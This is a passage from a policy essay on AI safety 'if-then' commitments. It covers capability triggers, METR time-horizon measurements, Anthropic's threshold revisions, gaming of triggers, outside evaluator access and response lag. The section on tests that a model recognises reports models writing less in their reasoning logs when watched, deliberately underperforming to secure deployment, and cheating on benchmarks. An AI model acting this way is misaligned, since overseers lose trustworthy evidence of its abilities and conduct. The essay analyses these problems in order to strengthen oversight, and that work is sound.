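Some of what held the participants back may have disappeared by 2026. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, errors that a better model or specialised software could avoid. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written explanation. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so getting good help from a model may also take skill. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training, and 40 percent of the people with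 models never uploaded a photograph of their work.

The trial was in some ways easier than Karnofsky's example, in which a malicious novice would have to find materials and set up a laboratory. But it was much shorter than the six months in his example, and participants could not study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Nobody can use them to rule out or confirm a large benefit from 2026 models.

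The trial was also too slow to give early warning. Its last session was in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, so even a clear result would have arrived about nine months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. A laboratory trial on this schedule can only check whether an earlier warning was justified.

### METR's time horizon

Developers and governments also want an indicator of how much work an AI can do alone, since that bears on cyberattacks and automated AI research. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

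To find it, METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the curve has the form:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

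If the horizon h doubled at a steady rate, it would make a convenient trigger, because the gap between the trigger and the dangerous level would correspond to a predictable amount of notice. If h doubles every T months, a trigger at 1/k of the dangerous level gives T × log₂(k) months of warning. With a doubling time of four months, a trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level gives eight months. If progress sped up so that h doubled every two months, the same trigger would give only four. Using the formula also requires knowing the dangerous level, and nobody has established how long a horizon an AI needs before it becomes a catastrophic risk.

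Models then reached the limit of what the test could measure reliably. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its older set of tasks, because only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. Fitting the curve requires tasks shorter than the horizon, which the model usually completes, and longer tasks, which it usually fails. With only five long tasks, one more success raises the model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points, and most of the estimate has to come from extrapolating the curve beyond the tasks that constrain it.

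Small choices in the analysis start to matter at that point. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of older models less. Scores can also depend on how evaluators count cheating, as METR (2026) found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and some models may recognise that they are being tested. A test that becomes less precise as models approach worrying capability levels is a poor trigger for restrictions.

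METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's update to its time horizon measurements added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

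Those weak results matter because AI research needs judgement as well as code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's time-horizon measure greatly overstates what models can do in real research. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Automatically scored tests favour problems that are tidier than real work.

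Naam's evidence may understate the improvement, because employees may give harder jobs to better models, and his data include little or nothing from Anthropic. But if he is even partly right, a horizon trigger would take effect well before a model could do the research that makes automation dangerous. That gap is a problem only if it is unpredictable, since a chart that always ran a year ahead of real work would give excellent early warning.

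### An early warning that may have come late

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research by the pace of progress itself, which avoids the problem of proxies. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to it. Anthropic must also find it plausible that AI caused the speed-up, instead of extra computing power or other inputs.

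A threshold based on the speed of progress tracks the danger closely but gives less notice. A company has to watch progress long enough to tell a doubling in speed from a few good months, and by then the faster progress is already under way. Because the threshold includes the word "expects", the company can act on a forecast, but only if it trusts the forecast enough to accept the consequences.

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold that Cotra thought it had already crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this early warning threshold even earlier, by 15 July, though it agreed that the models at that date posed little catastrophic risk. METR published that view almost four months after that date.

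Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. Anthropic gave evaluators unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

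Before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically accelerate the company's research. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so it would not have settled whether the model had crossed one.

The low risk in July is somewhat reassuring, because a warning should come before the danger, but a company cannot act on a warning that it recognises only in hindsight.

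### Bank capital, a trigger with a record

American banking has a much older rule of this kind. In the 1980s, regulators often let failing savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, under which a bank's capital (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses) determines what regulators must do.

The law sorts banks into five classes, from well capitalised to critically undercapitalised. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital, and the restrictions tighten as capital falls. If a bank's tangible equity drops to 2 percent of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document why another course would be better. Legislators worried, as advocates of if-then commitments do, that the people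 in charge would find reasons to wait.

*Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how the system performed in the financial crisis that began in 2007. More than 300 insured institutions had failed, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that never went through it.

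The GAO blamed the use of capital as the indicator. Problems usually appear in a bank's loans, earnings or management before they reduce its capital, which falls only once the bank records the losses. Many banks could no longer be saved by the time their capital fell below the required level. The GAO found that other measures, including asset quality and access to cash, helped to predict failure and gave earlier signs of distress.

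Silicon Valley Bank showed the same weakness in 2023. Its capital ratios still put it in the top regulatory class when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of its bonds, but accounting rules did not require most of that loss to appear in its regulatory capital. The GAO has since asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on something other than capital.

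The capital trigger had some value. Regulators told the GAO that it encouraged banks to hold more capital and supervisors to watch it more closely, and a count of bank failures leaves out banks that raised money to avoid the restrictions. Still, the number often moved too late, even though it was precise, legally defined and reported every quarter. Thresholds based on the observed speed of AI research also risk triggering too late. Biology question sets have the opposite fault of triggering too early, since models passed some of them before anyone could show that the models made much difference in a laboratory.

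### What would show that an indicator leads

The GAO could test its indicators against the records of hundreds of banks that failed and many more that survived. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, but researchers can check whether a quick, early test predicts the result of a slower, more realistic one.

To check whether a test for biological weapons capability gives early warning, researchers would choose a question set and a trigger score in advance, then run the same harmless laboratory trial with several generations of models. The test would give early warning if models passed the trigger score at least one generation before novices using them did clearly better in the laboratory, and if that gap was longer than developers need to install safeguards. If novices' laboratory results improved before models passed the score, the test would be too late. If successive models passed the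 score but novices' results never improved, the test would be a false alarm.

These trials would have to be large. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times the size of Hong and colleagues' trial. Counting the steps each person completes, as they did, would make a smaller trial more informative.

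For automated research, METR or another auditor could use test scores alone to forecast how much a company's progress will speed up over the next six months, record the forecast, and later compare it with the company's internal data. A few accurate forecasts at different companies would be much better evidence that the tests give early warning than a smooth curve would. The auditor would also have to publish enough for others to check the comparison. Anthropic's redactions made that kind of checking difficult in November.

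Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether an ability exists, rather than how likely or harmful its use would be. Historical data will not help much, because records of past cyberattacks rarely note whether the attacker used AI, and estimates of the damage vary widely. Measuring what people can do without AI will also become harder as it spreads into ordinary work. Anthropic's planning trial used the tools available in 2023 as its baseline, which gets harder to recreate every year.

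Even a perfect early record would be limited evidence that an indicator is reliable. Researchers would need to see it succeed in nine independent cases without a miss to be 95 percent confident that it catches more than 71 percent of real dangers. The ASL-3 activation is one case, and nobody yet knows whether to count it as a success.

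## How triggers can be gamed

An indicator that has worked well may stop working once a burdensome restriction depends on it. The developer then has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. New training methods can weaken the link between the measurement and the danger, even if nobody intends it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would elsewhere.

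### Reasons not to declare a threshold

Karnofsky has described the developer's incentive as an Anthropic insider. Under the company's old policy, declaring that a model had reached the upper thresholds for biological weapons or AI research would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. The people preparing for ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, knew that this could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions, but he wished it were not in that position.

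Karnofsky was well placed to notice this pressure, and companies rarely admit to it. But he was also using it to argue for a looser policy, and outsiders cannot check whether the decisions were reasonable. Williams and Freund list the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for version 3, and note that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. They are relaying the company's reasoning, so their account does not independently confirm Karnofsky's. They add that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the escape clause to carry on, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot.

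In the cost model, s is the chance that a test detects the danger, and h is the chance that the developer honours the rule after detection. A developer that explains away a test result lowers s. It never has to break the rule, so it can keep a perfect record of compliance, and to outsiders the missed detection looks like an honest failure of measurement.

A developer can game a trigger without falsifying anything. It usually chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into elicitation, and interprets results near the threshold. It also decides which models to count. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised one estimate of the speedup in its progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Someone who saw only the public models could have argued that there had been a one-time jump rather than a lasting change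 of pace.

### The rewritten research thresholds

Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for automated AI research, and version 3 replaced them with one. Williams and Freund quote the wording of all three:

| | AI R&D-4 (old) | AI R&D-5 (old) | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could... | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | have "the ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | compress "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year" |
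| What someone would measure | Whether it can do one junior job | Growth in effective compute | The pace of AI progress |
| What Anthropic would then do | Make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Protect its weights from state hackers, as people generally understood the policy | Complete the listed safety projects |

The new wording is more exact than AI R&D-5's. It replaces "dramatic", which could mean almost anything, with a specific rate of two years of progress in one. The dates fix a baseline, so the company can't come to treat a faster pace as normal. "AI progress" is broader than "effective scaling", though, and leaves more room to argue about what counts. Anthropic had already been using the two-years-in-one test as its working definition of AI R&D-5, so adding the test to the wording is not evidence of gaming.

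Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. The word "fully" in its definition excluded a model that still needed help, but "entry-level" and "remote-only" limited the test to one junior job without physical work. A model could probably do that job long before it doubled the pace of AI progress, so dropping AI R&D-4 removed the earlier trigger. It also removed Anthropic's promise to make the affirmative case, though the company's Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

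A later revision clarified that a doubled rate of progress refers to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and the distinction turned out to matter a great deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's figures for both. Employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Benchmark scores, on Anthropic's own version of a capabilities index, were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have easily passed a threshold based on productivity, but it was so close to the one based on capabilities that the evidence could support either conclusion about whether it had passed.

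There were good reasons for the clarification. The productivity figure came from interviews and informal polls, and METR had pointed out in May that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still spend most of the day waiting for experiments to finish. However, the clarification, the other revision to the research threshold and the removal of AI R&D-4 all made a model less likely to trigger anything, and Anthropic made these changes as its models were approaching the threshold.

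This pattern would appear whether a company was gaming its threshold or honestly correcting a rule that was too easily triggered. Records showing that Anthropic measured a result before rewriting the definition would be much stronger evidence of gaming, but no such records are public. A revision that made the trigger easier to reach would be some evidence against gaming.

The August 2026 Risk Report is a partial test of the claim that burdensome consequences discourage honest declarations, because version 3 had already removed most of those consequences. Anthropic still concluded that its models had not reached the research threshold, while METR later found it plausible that they had. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because models had reached the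 top of its best task-based tests. Fear of having to pause doesn't explain Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold well. Either the evidence was unclear, or the company had other reasons to avoid a declaration that might alarm its customers and regulators.

### How few thresholds are numbers

Other companies' thresholds leave even more room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. The criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion missing from a framework got 0, and phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria and another for governance, and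 two more checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33, and the median was 18. On numerical capability thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Most used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Safeguards were even less exact, since no company scored above 10 percent for measurable limits on misuse protections, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A company whose triggers and safeguards are both vague can honestly claim to have followed its policy almost whatever it does.

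The scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI, the research group behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

OpenAI had one of the few numerical thresholds. For AI that improves itself, it specified a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of pace, so if both companies tripled their pace, only Anthropic would cross its threshold. A number makes it easier to tell whether a company has crossed its threshold, but the company can still choose a number it is unlikely to reach soon.

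The most suspicious case that Stelling and colleagues describe is xAI's. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results. The timing does not prove why xAI removed the thresholds, but a threshold offers no protection if a company can remove it after its model exceeds it.

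### When compute stops tracking capability

A compute threshold is harder to dispute because an auditor can check how many chips a company used and for how long, and the model cannot influence the result. But compute indicates capability only while developers turn compute into capability in roughly the same way.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. According to Epoch, this was because OpenAI was getting better returns from additional reasoning training on a smaller model than from a larger initial training run. A computing-power threshold set between the two would have exempted GPT-5 even though it covered the less capable GPT-4.5.

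OpenAI had ordinary reasons to choose the cheaper method, whether or not it was trying to avoid a rule, and so would any competitor. Rodriguez (2026) compares a compute limit to limiting the fuel in a car, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. A threshold on training compute also does not count the compute a model uses while answering, which can be large for reasoning models.

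Compute thresholds become a less accurate guide to capability over time. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, after two years a model just under the European Union's threshold would match one that previously needed nine times as much compute. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies train models that exceed the threshold but are far less capable than the leading ones. Regulators would miss a growing number of dangerous models and examine a growing number of harmless ones, even if every developer reported its compute honestly.

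Regulators could adjust the compute threshold for gains in efficiency, as Anthropic's first policy did by measuring effective compute. But someone has to estimate the gains, and the developer has the best data. The adjustment makes the measurement more relevant, but it also brings back some of the discretion that a raw compute threshold is useful for avoiding.

### Tests that a model recognises

Rodriguez reports that testers of OpenAI's Astra found the model could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its reasoning log, it wrote much less there. Researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after inferring that a high score would prevent their deployment.

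Tests of how a model behaves are weakened most when the model recognizes that it is being tested, because good conduct is then weak evidence of what it would do at other times. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends partly on evidence from behavioral tests, because whether a model would carry out sabotage matters as well as whether it could.

A model that recognises a test is less of a problem when the test measures capability, because the model must also hold back to distort the result. Astra's results in hacking tests led OpenAI to pause its largest training run, so Astra did not hold back much in those tests. A developer can make it harder for a model to hide an ability by training it further on the task, though nobody can be sure that this always works. The danger is greatest for a rule that treats a low score as proof of safety, because a model could satisfy the rule by failing deliberately.

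Models can also make themselves look more capable than they are. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Less dramatic cheating can still ruin a measurement. In METR's evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

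If the horizon doubles every four months, the range from 11.3 to 270 hours represents about a year and a half of progress. A trigger set at 40 hours would be far from being reached under one scoring method and already crossed under the other two. METR considers its older tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours, and the two higher estimates were well above that.

No way of scoring a model that cheats on a test is clearly right. The model has found a flaw in the test and has not shown that it can do the task. But it might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Finding and exploiting flaws is also a worrying ability in itself. A rule that uses the test result therefore has to specify beforehand how to score cheating. Otherwise a developer could calculate the result each way and choose the one it preferred.

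### Evaluators inside the company

The remedy that got the most attention in late 2026 was to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Amodei proposed this in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An evaluator with this access could see unreleased models, learn how staff ran the tests and notice results the company had left out.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as its assessor. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company while having other significant business with it.

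METR was a more convincing choice. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, and that Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. METR may also say what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

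Most evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access. METR was then the only organisation at the top. Evaluators at the bottom, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle get more information and can publish without permission.

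METR had worked under stricter terms shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. That speaks well of Anthropic's conduct on this occasion, but the power to veto a review can discourage evaluators from writing a harsh one.

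METR's investigation of research at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that deeper access helps. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing employees. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected. METR then reached a less favourable view than Anthropic had on whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold in July. Outsiders with only the public report would have had little basis for that disagreement.

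The same investigation also showed the limits. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one announced in October, probably because the work had started earlier. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where Anthropic's heavy redactions left gaps, but they still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

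OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short pilots. Evaluators cannot use the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to:

| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; information from talks with employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
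| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to help monitor training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say so if the company refuses to confirm something. These protections are valuable, and narrow projects can be useful too. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after three weeks of testing. But thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI is following its own safety commitments,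 the check that would matter most if a company were avoiding declaring that it had reached a threshold.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the researchers said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties.

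By late November, thezvi had concluded that neither company was giving evaluators everything it had promised. He attributes part of this to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property, which would lead even a company with nothing else to hide to withhold information. This problem will probably get worse as AI does more of the research, because the best evidence that a company has found a way to speed up its work may also reveal how to do it.

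### Several indicators at once

A trigger that depends on several indicators is harder to game than one that depends on a single score. Suppose three tests each have a 70 percent chance of detecting a real danger and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. The table uses the cost model's other values, with a 90 percent chance of a timely response and a developer that always complies:

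| Trigger | Detects danger | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 70% | 10% | 10.1 |
| At least two of three tests | 78% | 3% | 8.2 |
| Any one of three tests | 97% | 27% | 7.1 |

With one test, the rule is slightly worse than restricting now, which costs 10. With three tests, either version of the rule is better than restricting now. Requiring only one positive result causes many more false alarms but still has the lowest cost. It also limits the developer's discretion, because the developer would have to explain away every positive result to avoid the trigger.

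Using several tests has no advantage over using one if they all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises one test and deliberately underperforms on it may do the same on the others, and a developer that wants to avoid declaring that the trigger has been met may interpret all the results generously.

The indicators that trigger a restriction should have different weaknesses. Compute records become a less reliable guide to capability as methods improve, but the model has no easy way to influence them. Automated tasks are quick to run, but models can cheat on them. The speed of a company's progress is harder to fake, though it gives less warning. A rule that combined these indicators would force a developer to explain any conflict between them. The rule would also have to state how many indicators are enough to trigger the restriction, or the developer could choose the one that suited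 it after seeing the results.

### Who sets the line and who must prove it

Rodriguez argues that an independent auditor or government body should set and enforce the thresholds, because each company now sets its own, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes. This would deal directly with cases like xAI's. It would also hold competitors to the same standard, so OpenAI could not have a threshold more than twice as high as Anthropic's.

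An outside body would still have to write a good threshold, and Anthropic's difficulties suggest that this is hard even for people with full access to the models. The body would also depend on companies for information and might be slow to correct a faulty definition. Its independence would prevent a company from changing the threshold for its own benefit, but would not address compute drift or test recognition.

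Holding companies to the thresholds they write for themselves could encourage them to write vague ones. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to prove that a company violated a precise threshold than a promise to watch for "meaningful uplift". Anthropic already has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another to guide their work. He supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how to specify one that a determined company would find hard to game.

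A developer benefits from weak tests and missing data when somebody else has to show that its model is dangerous. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe makes those gaps count against it, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. Anthropic's old policy placed the burden of proof on the developer in this way for the ASL-3 decision.

This remedy is vulnerable to models that hide their abilities. The simplest argument for safety is that a model can't do the dangerous thing, and the usual evidence is a low test score. Once models can recognise tests, a developer would also need evidence that the score reflects the model's best effort, or that the safeguards would hold even if the model had underperformed. This is much harder to show, and a developer facing a long delay would be under pressure to overstate the evidence.

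Someone other than the developer therefore has to judge the argument, and they need enough access to repeat the tests and the authority to reject the conclusion. METR had much of that access at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but it could only publish its disagreement.

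## Whether the response can come in time

A developer that reads a warning correctly still has to act on it, usually while its next model is in training. The response lag runs from when a model crosses the trigger level to when the safeguards work. Weeks may pass before anyone tests the model. The tests take time to run, people argue about what the results mean, and engineers then have to build whatever the rule requires. In the cost model, a rule whose other parts were good did better than restricting now only if the chance of finishing all this in time stayed above about 73 percent.

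### How low the trigger has to be

Suppose that a measured capability doubles every d months and that the whole response takes T months. Between the trigger and the working safeguard, the capability goes through T/d doublings, so it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). If it must not pass the dangerous level before the safeguard works, the trigger can be no higher than:

Trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−T/d)

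If a response takes a year and the capability doubles every seven months, the capability will double about 1.7 times before the response is ready, so the trigger has to be set at about 30 percent of the dangerous level. If the capability doubles every four months, it will double three times, and the trigger has to be set at 12.5 percent.

| Response lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
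|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

A developer that prepares its response in advance can set the trigger closer to the dangerous level. If the measured capability doubles every four months, doing half the work beforehand cuts the lag from twelve months to six, so the developer can raise the trigger from 12.5 percent of the dangerous level to 35 percent.

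If a developer underestimates the pace of progress, its safeguards can arrive too late. A developer that expects a seven-month doubling time might set its trigger at 30 percent of the dangerous level. If the capability actually doubles every four months, it reaches the dangerous level just under seven months after the trigger. The safeguards arrive five months later, when the capability is about 2.4 times the dangerous level. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, and a change like that could cause this error.

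The formula also assumes smooth growth, but developers test their models at intervals. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's framework called for tests at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A model can grow by almost that much between tests, and the buffer has to cover that growth too.

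Everything so far assumes that development continues during the response. If a developer stops training at the trigger, the capability stays roughly where it is, so the buffer only needs to cover the time spent testing and arguing. But training then has to remain stopped until the safeguards are ready. If they take a year to build, the developer must either set the trigger very low or halt training for about a year.

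### What an early trigger gives back

A lower trigger catches more harmless models. If a model is at an eighth of the dangerous level, the measured capability must double three more times to reach that level, and progress may stall before then. The test may also turn out to measure something that would never become dangerous.

The cost model can show the effect. The three rules below differ in how early they trigger, and each has invented values for the chance of a timely response and the rate of false alarms. The other values are the same as for the rule with good parts, and restricting now costs 10.

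| Trigger | Response in time | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 50% | 10% | 14.1 |
| Early | 90% | 40% | 9.3 |
| Very early | 98% | 80% | 11.1 |

Moving from the late trigger to the early one is well worth the extra false alarms. Moving to a still earlier trigger makes the rule worse than restricting now, because it restricts nearly as many harmless models and still misses some dangerous ones. The only benefit of waiting was that harmless models went unrestricted, and a trigger so low that every model sets it off removes that benefit. The table probably makes the earlier triggers look better than they are, since it assigns the same penalty to a restriction whenever it begins.

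Two triggers can work better than one. In a proposal for a hypothetical government project to build very powerful AI, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which work must pause. A false alarm at the lower level takes up only some attention. A company could go further and start building safeguards at the lower level, so that little work remains when a model reaches the upper one. Anthropic did something like this when it began preparing ASL-3 protections before it knew whether its next top model would need them.

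### Twenty months to ASL-3

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and activated the ASL-3 protections 20 months later, in May 2025. Building the safeguards took at most that long, since the work did not all begin on the first day.

In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the filters against jailbreaks and their defence against thousands of hours of attempts to break them. Graders counted an attempt as successful if the model's answer covered enough of the topics that a useful harmful answer would include. A heavily tested version therefore existed four months before Anthropic switched the protections on. Much of the remaining work was the routine task of fitting the filters into products that many teams and partner companies ran. If a capability doubled every four months, it would double during that stage alone, so a trigger that allowed for the delay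 would have to be set at half the level otherwise possible.

The filters covered only a narrow class of harmful information, and Anthropic expected them to need repairs, writing that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". Anthropic kept improving them, and eight months after activation *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presented a version that judges an answer together with the conversation around it, which makes a harmful exchange harder to disguise. This version runs its most computationally demanding checks only on suspicious content. By its developers' own assessment, it is robust enough for commercial use and needs much less computation. These improvements suggest that a safeguard can be in force while still at a fairly early stage of development.

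The limits on outgoing data relied on model weights being large. A thief who can send a gigabyte per second could steal a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes. If the network allows only a megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, and security staff have a good chance of noticing it. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it said it expected "over time" to bring the limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker already deep in its systems, so they were evidently not that low yet. Karnofsky thinks the company would probably have met the easier reading of the ASL-3 security standard without these limits.

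This is the best-documented case of a response that was ready on time. The protections were running when Claude Opus 4 went on sale. The circumstances were favorable, however. The company knew roughly what it would need long beforehand, the filters had a narrow job, and the standard did not require the company to withstand a major state's hackers. The laboratory trial of models from that period suggests that a few months' delay would probably have done little harm.

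### Keeping out a state

Safeguards against states take much longer to put in place. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how company policies borrowed their security levels from a report by the research organisation RAND. RAND's third level is meant to stop hacking groups without state backing, and the levels above it are meant to stop states. Painter, METR's policy director, notes that people disagree about whether a company could stop a state at all, or for how long.

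Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to build this security within about two years without something like a pause. Putting security far enough ahead of everything else would have had a similar effect, because Anthropic might have had to offer its models only in very limited settings. He was defending the decision to drop the requirement, so he had a reason to see it as impossible. But RAND's report, which had no Anthropic authors, described its highest level of security as unattainable at the time.

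By the formula, even if Anthropic could have finished in exactly two years, the trigger would have had to be set at 9 percent of the dangerous level with a seven-month doubling time, or at 1.6 percent with a four-month one. A developer would reach such a trigger long before anyone could say whether the danger was real. A developer that waited for a clearer sign would need to stop for two years or more.

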